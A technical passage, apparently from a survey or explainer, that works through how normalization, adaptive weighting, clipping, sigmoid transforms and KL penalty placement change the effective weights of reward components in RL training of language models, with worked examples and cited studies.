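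A small constant ε added to the standard deviation, or a floor under it, most affects components with little spread. If ε is 0.01, a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 loses half its weight, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 2%. The code for *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also uses a threshold. It divides centred rewards by s + ε only if their standard deviation s exceeds 0.000001, which is also the value of ε. Rewards with a spread just above the threshold are therefore scaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, while those just below it stay at about 0.000001.

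### Details that change only a common factor

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance is usually harmless. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* compares the two for nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0. The variance is 0.0667 with n and 0.075 with n − 1, so the standard deviations differ by 6%. The difference is 15% for groups of four and under 1% for groups of 64.

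Every component changes by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same, but a KL penalty outside the normalizer gains or loses some weight relative to them. If the code scores some components on only part of the group, n differs between components, and so does the factor.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Some methods also use training statistics to change the weights, so the declared weight is only a starting value or one of several multipliers.

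Rangapur and colleagues used such a method for OCRia-1, their document-transcription model. Its reward components form 16 panels, each with a weight ωⱼ. The code measures the standard deviation σⱼ of each panel within groups, averages it over the step, and keeps a running value Sⱼ. After 15 warm-up steps, it adjusts the weights:

Sⱼ ← 0.9 Sⱼ + 0.1 σⱼ

ωⱼ ← ωⱼ · min(1, max(0.3, Sⱼ / 0.05))

This rule has the opposite effect to standardization. If a panel's spread falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the rule halves its weight per point, whereas standardization would double it. The rule is meant to reduce the weight of panels on which the responses no longer differ. But a panel can also have a low average spread because it applies to few pages. If a chart panel has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a tenth of the pages and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.02 and the panel loses 60% of its weight. Rangapur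 and colleagues can exempt a panel whose spread is low because the model is stuck, so a declaration would also need to list any exemptions.

The printed formula has a more important ambiguity. Because ωⱼ appears on both sides, applying the update at every step would compound the reductions. With Sⱼ at 0.025, the weight would fall to a thousandth of its original value in ten steps, and it could not recover through this rule because the factor never exceeds 1. But the accompanying text says a panel loses at most 70% of its weight, which is true only if the factor always multiplies the original weight. The code probably does this, but a declaration must specify which weight the factor multiplies. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the weight at each step as a fixed base weight times three changing factors.

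SAW, a method from He and colleagues, recalculates the weights from each batch alone, so reductions cannot build up. It divides each component's standard deviation by its mean to get the coefficient of variation, then sets the component's weight to its share of the sum of all the coefficients. Developers can multiply these weights by fixed priorities. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). A check that 5% of responses pass therefore gets 19 times the weight of one that 95% pass, although both have the same standard deviation.

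The coefficient also depends on the reward's zero point, which normally has no effect on the advantage. For rewards that can be zero or negative, SAW first subtracts the lowest possible score. If a component has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, its coefficient is 0.20 when the lowest possible score is −3 and 0.08 when it is −10. Adding a severe penalty that almost never applies could therefore cut a component's weight by more than half.

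The gains from SAW were small. In four comparisons on tool calling, it raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. All the experiments used only two rewards.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, adjust weights according to how far each reward is from a target. They trained a model to judge answers by simulating a panel discussion, with rewards for the outcome, the quality of the discussion, efficiency and format. Every five steps, the code compares a reward's average with its target and calculates a new weight:

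w̃ = w · (1 + a · (target − average))

w ← 0.3 w + 0.7 w̃

The constant a is 0.5 when the average is below the target and 0.1 when it is above. Here the changes are meant to compound, within limits of 3 to 10 for the outcome weight and 1 to 4 for the others. The outcome weight starts at 5, and its target is 0.95. If the average stayed at 0.55, the weight would rise to 5.7 after one update and 9.5 after five, which take only 25 training steps.

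The method hardly lowers the weights of rewards that the model has mastered, although Qian and colleagues describe it as moving weight away from them. The format target is 0.99, and if the highest possible format score is 1, the format weight can fall by at most 0.07% per update. The format reward loses influence mainly because the other weights rise.

Replacing fixed weights with these adjustments raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. Qian and colleagues did not test fixed weights set to the values the adaptive run reached, so the gain may come from a better balance rather than from the adjustment itself. They also give no starting weight for efficiency, one of the four rewards, so an outsider could not reconstruct the weights even from a full log of the scores.

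Automatic adjustment can also make training unstable. Xu and colleagues first tried to give every component an equal share of the total reward by raising the weights of components with a small share and lowering the others. They calculated the shares from each component's average score, but subtracting the baseline removes that average from the advantage. A component that gives every response the same score can therefore have a large share and no influence.

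The weights and several scores swung, and between steps 200 and 400 the model largely stopped using its image-search tool. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the model learned an easy skill, lost it when the weight fell, and had to relearn it. Their later method, which uses the fixed base weights, avoided the collapse in tool use. On 100 difficult medical questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with this method and 21 with the equal-share method.

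## Clipping and squashing rewards

Reward clipping replaces any score beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Scores within the limits keep their weight, but beyond them the weight per point is zero, because a further rise or fall doesn't change the clipped score. Standardization multiplies a component by the same number for every response that shares a mean and standard deviation. Clipping changes the weight for only some responses, so its effect can't be expressed as a single number.

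### Clipping before or after the sum

In the four-response example, the code could clip the weighted total to between −1 and 1, or apply the same limits to style alone before adding it to correctness. After GRPO standardizes the totals, the advantages are:

| Response | Correctness | Style | No clipping | Total clipped | Style clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
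| 2 | 1 | 4 | +1.34 | +0.82 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1.34 | −1.63 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | +0.45 | +0.82 | −0.98 |

Clipping the total at 1 lowers response 2, the stylish correct answer, from 1.6 to 1 and response 4, the stylish wrong answer, from 1.2 to 1. The two now tie, so the total no longer distinguishes them by correctness. Clipping also reduces the standard deviation of the totals from 0.447 to 0.245, which raises the weight of correctness from 1.79 to 3.27 per point for responses below the limit. Response 3 could not gain the full 3.27 by becoming correct, because its total, now 0.4, would be clipped at 1 before reaching 1.2.

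The correlations with the advantage barely reflect this, falling from 0.45 to 0.41 for correctness and from 0.60 to 0.55 for style.

Clipping only the style scores turns them into 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their weighted standard deviation drops from 0.45 to 0.09, compared with 0.40 for correctness, and both correct answers now rank above both wrong ones. Correctness's contribution share rises from 40% to 110% and style's falls from 60% to −10%, although the declared weights are still 0.8 and 0.2. The same limits would have changed nothing if the scorer had rated style from 0 to 1, so readers need the range of the scores to judge the effect of a declared limit.

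### When a severe violation costs no more than a mild one

Suppose a safety scorer gives 0 to a harmless answer, −2 to a rude one and −20 to one that reveals a customer's password. If scores are clipped at a lower limit of −1, the rude answer and the leaking answer both score −1. If the leaking answer is slightly better written, it then gets a higher total reward than the rude one.

A penalty with a built-in maximum has the same effect. In OCRia-1, the document-transcription model of Rangapur and colleagues, the length penalty starts when an output is about 1.3 times as long as the reference text and has a maximum of 1. For a 5,000-character reference text, the penalty reaches that maximum at 11,500 characters. A separate factor keeps reducing the credit for content, which falls to zero at about 20,700 characters. Beyond that, both length terms are the same for an output of 21,000 characters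 as for one of 50,000, although the repetition penalty may differ.

Equal penalties can also be deliberate. When a page contains a table, OCRia-1's format penalty is the same whether the output omits the table, uses the wrong markup for it or leaves it empty.

### What clipping protects against

One reason to clip rewards is to limit the effect of scoring errors. Suppose the style scorer mistakenly gives response 4 a score of 60 on its scale of 0 to 10. The total for response 4 becomes 12, and the advantages become −0.60, −0.44, −0.69 and +1.73. This single error makes the algorithm discourage response 2, the best answer, and cuts the weight of correctness from 1.79 to 0.17 per point.

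If the code clips style at 10 before the sum, response 2 has an advantage of +0.63. Response 4 still ranks first, but the damage is smaller. Since 10 is the top of the valid scale, clipping there preserves all differences between valid scores.

Clipping after standardization helps less, because the error has already changed the mean and standard deviation. Limiting the advantages to ±1 would lower response 4's advantage from 1.73 to 1 but leave response 2's at −0.44. In a group of G responses, no score can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a limit of 5 has no effect in groups of 26 or fewer. Xu and colleagues use a limit of 5 for medical answers, which can take effect because they measure the mean and standard deviation before training.

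When a reward has several parts, limiting each part before summing also lets a model gain reward for improving one part while another is still far off. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (2026) trains models to place geometric objects so that they satisfy many constraints at once. A common reward for this task is exp(−S), up to a constant, where S is the sum of the squared errors. If two constraints have errors of 0.5 and 5, the reward is about 10⁻¹¹, and fixing the first constraint leaves it near zero. The paper instead adds up one bounded reward per constraint. If each reward were exp(−error²), fixing the first constraint would increase the total by 0.22. However, reducing the large error from 5 to 4 would still barely increase the reward.

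### Reward, advantage and ratio clipping

Advantage clipping limits the advantage after the components are combined and the baseline is subtracted. Like clipping the total reward, it can give responses with different component scores the same advantage.

PPO's ratio clipping doesn't depend on the size of the reward. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* explains, only the upper limit applies to a token with a positive advantage, and only the lower limit to one with a negative advantage. Once the probability ratio passes that limit, every reward component stops contributing gradient at that token, so the components' relative weights there don't change. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a version that clips whole responses, that a KL penalty in the loss keeps its full gradient when the reward gradient drops to zero.

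A newer method limits the product of the ratio and the advantage. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, replace PPO's objective with:

clip(ratio × advantage, −α, α)

A constant has no gradient, so this objective ignores responses beyond the limit instead of capping their influence at the limit. If α and all ratios were 1 in the unclipped four-response example, responses 2 and 3 would contribute nothing, and the update would only discourage the plain correct answer and encourage the stylish wrong one.

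In eight comparisons on mathematics, the method improved the best accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO. Huang and colleagues argue that very easy and very hard prompts produce the extreme values and are less useful for training. This argument does not directly apply to a combined reward, where an extreme value may come from a response that does well on every component.

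### The Atari agents

Reward clipping became common through research on video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven Atari games with the same algorithm and settings. Because the scales of scores differ greatly between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. For their 2015 agent, DQN, they clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect when rewards are whole numbers.

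With clipped rewards, the agent learned to collect rewards often, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns up to 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). A ghost can therefore be worth 64 pellets in the game, but after clipping a ghost is worth the same as one pellet.

Van Hasselt and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced clipping with a method called PopArt. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action, and PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict. The network predicts standardized values, and the code converts them back by multiplying by σ and adding μ. Each time μ and σ change, the code adjusts the weights W and the bias b of the last layer:

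W_new = (σ / σ_new) W

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

The adjustment keeps the converted predictions the same when μ and σ change. For example, a standardized prediction of 0.5 converts to 2 when μ is 1 and σ is 2. If μ rises to 3 and σ to 4, the adjustment changes the prediction to −0.25, which still converts to 4 × (−0.25) + 3 = 2. All rewards in a game share one σ, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

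PopArt also solved the practical problem that had motivated clipping, which was that with raw rewards, any step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Across 95% of the 57 test games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt.

Clipping also changed how the agents behaved. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts and scored higher, while the agent with clipping treated ghosts like pellets. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level. The agent with clipping shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the PopArt agent scored less partly because both agents valued only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

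PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. With scores scaled by random and human play, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%, so a few large gains account for most of the average. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping had a significantly higher mean score than the other methods it compared. It explains that many Atari games happen to favor a player who collects points often, regardless of how many points each reward is worth. Clipping worked well because it suited how these games are scored, but language-model rewards may not have this property.

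Removing clipping without replacing it can be worse than either keeping it or replacing it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents on all 57 games at once. Without clipping or PopArt, the agents learned nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt's running mean of returns exceeded 2,500 in one game and stayed below 15 in another.

PopArt also has limits. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on a simple catching game, with 12 random seeds per setting. When the researchers multiplied the rewards by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. When they divided the rewards by 1,000, the agent didn't learn with or without PopArt. At the original scale, the agent scored slightly higher without PopArt (0.993) than with it (0.975).

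### Clipping in language-model training

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) follows the Atari convention only in part. It lists clipping among the standard settings for its Atari agents, but scales the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* standardizes the reward model's scores and then clips them to between −δ and δ. One of the limits it tested was δ = 0.3. If scores follow a normal distribution, 76% of them lie beyond that limit, so most responses receive one of only two values. If the four-response example were a whole batch and the score were the weighted total, the clipped rewards would be −0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3. One correct and one wrong answer would receive each value, so correctness would be uncorrelated with the reward.

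The models in the paper had 7 billion parameters. Tight limits kept training stable for a time, but even with δ = 0.3, measures such as the distance from the original model kept rising, a sign that the model might still collapse into fixed patterns later. Looser limits led to higher rewards in the second half of training, but not necessarily to better human ratings. The paper recommends combining a loose limit with other constraints. Its final recipe clips the standardized reward before subtracting the KL penalty, so the penalty can keep growing after the reward reaches its upper limit.

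The choice of clipping range may matter little for a single reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, using a reward learned from worked solutions. It compared training without clipping to training with five different clipping ranges. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% with no clear trend, and the run without clipping tied for the best result. The experiment didn't test how clipping affects the balance between several rewards.

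Developers can also avoid the need for clipping by designing rewards with a bounded range, which prevents extreme totals. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that draw diagrams of business processes, scores each quality from 0 to 1 and combines the scores so that a valid output gets a total between 0 and 1 and an invalid one gets no less than −1.

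At the other extreme, GOPO discards the size of the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that it ranks the responses and calculates advantages from the ranks, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons and only the order of their scores is reliable. In the four-response example, standardizing the ranks instead of the totals would give the same advantages, because the totals are evenly spaced. The advantages would also stay the same if response 2 had a style score of 400. An extra point has no effect unless the response overtakes another, so a declared weight affects the advantages only through the ranking.

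### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid transformations

Squashing functions reduce the weight of extreme scores gradually. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response from the response's score and applies the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), to the difference d. The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. For stability, the method averages this probability over several reference responses.

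Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of the sigmoid:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The slope of each function is the number that multiplies the declared weight at a given score:

| Score relative to the reference | Clipped at ±1 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
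| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

The log-sigmoid flattens only high scores. In the earlier safety example, with a reference of 0, the rude answer gets −2.1 and the leaked password gets −20, so the severe violation still gets a much larger penalty. With the sigmoid, the values are 0.12 and almost 0, so most of the difference disappears.

Wang and colleagues argue that reward models cannot reliably distinguish one very good response from another. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10 under raw rewards, but by only 1.01 under the log-sigmoid.

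The transformation also changes what a sum of rewards means. Suppose one response beats the reference with a probability of 90% on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced response. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second, a ratio of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the sum measures the chance that it beats the reference on both.

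The reference scores take over the role of the weights. If a response is one point above the reference on harmlessness and one point below it on helpfulness, the slopes are 0.27 for harmlessness and 0.73 for helpfulness, so helpfulness counts 2.7 times as much per point even though the declared weights are equal. Wang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness worked best with raw rewards, so they raised the helpfulness reference instead of changing the weights in the transformed sum. A reader who saw only the equal weights would not know they had done this.

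In PPO experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards, by the largest margin when the policy had moved far from the original model. When training used a single reward, the transformation also reduced two habits that the reward models scored highly, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference value gave worse results than using raw rewards.

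GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo part of this. Suppose four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference on a single reward. Their transformed scores differ by less than 0.05, but standardization turns them into advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.92. The group regains its full influence, although the transformation was meant to make such differences count for little. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead would usually avoid this.

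### Statistics that reveal clipping

The most useful figure is the fraction of each component's scores that the code clips, reported separately for the upper and lower limits. When the code clips style scores in the four-response example, it clips 75% of them at the upper limit.

For rare penalties, the fraction of responses that hit the limit should be calculated only over those that received a penalty. If 1% of responses violate a rule and all of them hit the limit, the overall fraction is only 1%, but every violation receives the same penalty regardless of severity.

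The fraction clipped does not show how much information clipping removes, so a log should also give the standard deviation before and after clipping. For style, it falls from 2.24 to 0.43. It is also useful to log the share of response pairs within a group that differ before clipping and tie afterwards. Clipping the total creates one such tie among six pairs, between the stylish correct answer and the stylish wrong one. For a sigmoid or log-sigmoid, the average slope for each component serves the same purpose as the fraction clipped. All of these figures require the raw scores, so the code has to save them before clipping or squashing them.

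Training logs often include a clipping figure, but it usually measures something other than reward clipping. In sample code from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), `clip_frac` is the fraction of tokens whose probability ratio is outside PPO's clipping range. It can be zero even when the code clips every reward. It also counts some tokens that PPO's clipping does not affect, such as one with a ratio of 0.7 and a positive advantage, which still contributes to the update.

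## The KL penalty and other terms outside the normalizer

Some training terms bypass the reward normalizer, so their weight relative to the reward changes whenever the normalizer rescales the reward. The most common is the KL penalty. For one response, the penalty is β times the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the response. If the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the log-ratio is about 2.

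### Before or after the division

Suppose the responses in the four-response example have log-ratios of 2, 10, 4 and 8, and β is 0.04. If the code subtracts the penalty before standardizing, the totals are 0.72, 1.20, 0.24 and 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.346. Dividing by 0.346 gives a point of reward a weight of 2.89 and a unit of log-ratio a weight of 0.115. The second weight is still β times the first, so one point of reward offsets 25 units of log-ratio.

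Some PPO implementations, including the final recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, standardize the score first and then subtract the KL penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.447, a point of reward would then have a weight of 1/0.447 = 2.24 and a unit of log-ratio a weight of 0.04, so one point would offset 56 units. For the earlier prompt with four wrong answers, where the standard deviation is 0.1, one point would offset 250 units. Standard GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, so the penalty isn't divided by the standard deviation there either. A reader told only "β = 0.04, KL penalty in the reward" therefore can't tell whether the penalty is subtracted before or after standardization.

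Subtracting the penalty before normalization keeps the declared ratio, but β can then cancel, just as a small weight on brevity does when every answer is correct. If all four responses received the same reward, the advantages would be +1.26, −1.26, +0.63 and −0.63 for any positive β. With the penalty in the loss instead, the reward would contribute nothing to this group and the penalty would keep its declared weight.

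Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, object to this order for two further reasons. GRPO's division makes the objective a nonlinear function of the success rate, so a penalty inside the reward changes that function instead of only subtracting a separate term. Putting the penalty there also combines the penalties on individual tokens into one number that every token in the response shares. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed in their experiments with this placement.

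### Why division acts like a coefficient of βσ

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what the division does to a penalty in the loss. For one prompt and a very large group, GRPO maximizes

J = E[(r − r̄)/σ] − β · D

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards under the policy that generated the responses, and D is the divergence from the reference model. Both statistics are constants during the update, so multiplying J by σ doesn't change which policy is best for this prompt:

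σJ = E[r − r̄] − βσ · D

The reward is now in raw units, and the penalty's coefficient is βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With β = 0.04, the coefficient is 0.02 when σ is 0.5 and 0.004 when σ is 0.1.

For a pass-or-fail reward, those standard deviations correspond to success rates of 50% and about 99%. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ falls and the penalty loses weight relative to the reward, which makes it easier for the policy to concentrate further.

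Vojnovic and Yun also derive where this process ends. A stationary policy, one that the update leaves unchanged, satisfies the following condition for every response y that it can produce:

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (r(y) − r̄)/(βσ))

The denominator must be positive, so no such response can score βσ or more above the average. If a prompt has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and the policy gives the right one with probability p, then 1 − p must be less than β√(p(1 − p)). Solving for p gives p > 1/(1 + β²).

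With β = 0.04, which was the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, the final policy gives the right answer more than 99.8% of the time, as long as the reference model has some chance of giving it, however small. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at such values the final policy may mostly reflect the reward and hardly the reference model.

The result depends on group size and the form of the penalty. The table applies their conditions to a reference model that gives the right answer 1% of the time, with β = 0.04 throughout.

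| Objective | Wrong answers under the final policy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.16% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | about 1.5% |
| GRPO without division by σ, very large groups | 4.0% |
| Raw reward minus the standard KL penalty | about 1 in 700 million |

The KL penalty restrains the policy more when groups are small, because many small groups contain only right answers. In those groups the reward has no effect, so only the penalty changes the policy. About 89% of groups of eight contain only right answers when the success rate is 98.5%.

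The last row differs so much because GRPO's usual penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped version becomes very large when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. The standard version does not, and under it the best policy's odds of giving the right answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's, which is e²⁵ times here.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the βσ result for the standard penalty. When β is large, the divergence between the initial policy and the best one is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) for raw pass-or-fail rewards, where p is the initial success rate. After standardization it is about 1/(2β²), which matches the first formula with β replaced by βσ. A prompt with a 50% success rate would have about 25 times the divergence of one with a 1% success rate under raw rewards,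 but about the same divergence after standardization.

The same algebra makes experiments that remove the division harder to interpret. *Plan-R1* (2025), on trajectory planning, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO's division at least doubles the reward's weight against the penalty. If a developer tunes β with the division in place and then removes it, the penalty becomes at least twice as strong relative to the reward. *Plan-R1* replaces σ with a fixed constant to restore the balance between reward and penalty. An experiment that removes the division but keeps β fixed changes both the relative weight of the prompts and the relative strength of the penalty, so either change could have caused a difference in results.

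### The order in OpenAI's 2019 code

OpenAI's first RLHF code divides the reward and the penalty together, and does so twice. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* traces the steps:

1. For each token, the code computes the log-ratio between the policy and the original model and multiplies it by β.
2. It adds the reward model's score at the last token. The code has already put this score on a fixed scale with a gain and a bias.
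3. It whitens these token rewards over the minibatch, without removing their mean.
4. It computes the advantages and whitens them too, this time removing the mean.

The walkthrough's first step writes the penalty as +β times the log-ratio, but the formula of Ziegler and colleagues subtracts it. The walkthrough's example has three tokens with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, and a score of 0.4. With a β of 0.15 and the correct sign, the token rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The last reward is the score minus a penalty of 0.095.

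Neither whitening step changes this balance, so with a β of 0.15, one unit of log-ratio offsets 0.15 standard deviations of the reward model's score, measured on the original model's responses.

In the third step, the code adds the mean back at its original size after dividing by the standard deviation σ, so every token gets an extra mean × (1 − 1/σ) compared with plain division. This is harmless in OpenAI's code because every response has the same number of tokens (24 in the style tasks).

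If someone copied the function into a codebase where responses vary in length, the extra term would reward or penalize length. With a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it would subtract 0.04 per token. A response with 100 extra tokens would lose 4 from its total reward, while one raw point of score would add 5.

### When β changes during the run

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

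e = clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, but the changes compound. If the divergence stays at least 20% above the target, β doubles in 35 updates. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the original model, so the divergence is zero and β falls.

For the style tasks, the released code starts β at 0.15 with a KL divergence target of 6. If the divergence took 100 updates to come within 20% of that target, β would have fallen to about 0.02. The target therefore describes such a run better than the starting value. Anyone outside the project would need a log of β to reconstruct the penalty's weight.

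The controller also compensates for changes in the normalizer. If a new normalizer doubled the reward's weight, the policy would move away from the original model faster, and the controller would raise β until the divergence returned to its target.

Other methods change the coefficient for each response. *GuirlVG* (2025), a paper on training models to locate user-interface elements, multiplies β by the response's reward divided by the maximum reward. A response with half the maximum reward gets half the declared β, and one with zero reward gets no penalty. This scored 1.8% higher than the best fixed β in the paper's comparison.

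Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with coefficient β, each trained to its optimum, produce the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/k. Four rounds at 0.04 would therefore restrain the policy about as much as one round at 0.01.

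In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores followed this pattern. But resets produced a significantly higher true reward than a lower β did, so the two are not interchangeable in practice.

### Experiments on where to put the penalty

Code can't calculate the KL divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. Two estimators are common. If u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are:

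k1 = −log u

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The k1 and k3 estimates of the KL divergence both have the right average, but k3 is less noisy and never negative. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO uses k3 in the loss, while REINFORCE++ uses k1 in the reward, as does RLOO, which uses the mean reward of the other responses as its baseline.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct penalty. Differentiating k1 in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so a β of 1 adds noise but constrains the policy no more than a β of 0. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped.

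All of the restraint from k3 comes from its extra term, u − 1. Multiplying this term by any number λ multiplies the restraint by λ but leaves the average estimate unchanged. The logged KL estimate can therefore look normal even when the penalty does nothing.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

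| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient; stable | Zero gradient on average; often unstable |
| k3 | Wrong gradient; partial or complete collapse at every β | Gradient of the swapped divergence for each token; stable |

Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at a β of 0.05, the relative gain in accuracy over the other combination averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

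Using the same β in these comparisons does not guarantee that the penalty restrains the models equally. Lower values of β gave better results with both combinations, and the models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the original model on the swapped divergence. Some of the gap may therefore come from a stronger penalty at the same β.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a β of 0.001 and found little difference in reward, at equal KL divergence, between putting k3 in the loss and using a correct gradient. The difference between the methods was large when they trained a small model to imitate a much larger one, where the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but putting k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

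Shah and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the penalty when responses came from older versions of the policy, as happens when generation and training run in parallel. Both stable combinations prevented instabilities that appeared in that setting without a penalty. With fresh responses on a code-reasoning task, training without a penalty worked best.

Shah and colleagues' experiments don't test the βσ result, because they used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation. They do show that the KL estimator and its placement matter as much as the value of β. veRL, a widely used training library, has separate settings for the estimator and its placement, so a configuration that lists only β is incomplete.

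Yao and colleagues propose another placement for the KL penalty in GRPO. They standardize the reward alone and then subtract a penalty from each token's advantage, equal to β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. The penalty on an early token therefore also covers the later divergence it leads to, which the usual penalty in the loss leaves out. In their main large-model experiment, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less than with the penalty in the loss. The code still divides only the reward, so the coefficient in raw reward units is still βσ.

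### Entropy bonuses and auxiliary losses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens. If the bonus is a separate term in the loss with coefficient c, its weight in raw reward units is cσ, because GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ but does not divide the bonus. A coefficient of 0.001 is worth 0.0005 when σ is 0.5 and 0.0001 when σ is 0.1. The bonus therefore has the least weight relative to the reward on prompts where the policy has nearly settled on one answer, which is where a developer may most want to preserve variety.

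A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, as Ziegler and colleagues note. The penalty −β log(π/π_ref) splits into −β log π, which averages to β times the entropy, and β log π_ref, which favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. If a run applies a KL penalty of β and a separate entropy bonus of c at the same point in the objective, its total entropy weight is β + c.

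Developers sometimes add an auxiliary loss, for example one that keeps training the model on ordinary text so that it doesn't lose other skills. Its weight relative to the reward depends on σ in the same way, and also on how many groups give no reward signal because all their responses get the same reward. Suppose the share of groups that do give a signal falls from 80% to 20% as the model improves, while the auxiliary loss continues at full strength. If the code averages over all groups and the remaining signals stay the same size, the auxiliary loss's weight relative to the reward quadruples.

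PPO also trains a value function, usually with a squared-error loss. If all rewards double, the errors eventually double and the loss quadruples, while standardized advantages stay the same. The larger loss doesn't affect the policy if the value function is a separate network. If the two share layers, both the value loss and the policy loss update those layers, and the value loss's real weight depends on the reward scale as well as its declared coefficient.

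## Keeping penalties and safety constraints at their intended strength

A penalty for a serious failure is zero for most responses, so it barely varies until a violation occurs. If the code standardizes each reward separately, the penalty's strength depends mainly on how many responses in the group contain the violation.

### Rare and universal violations

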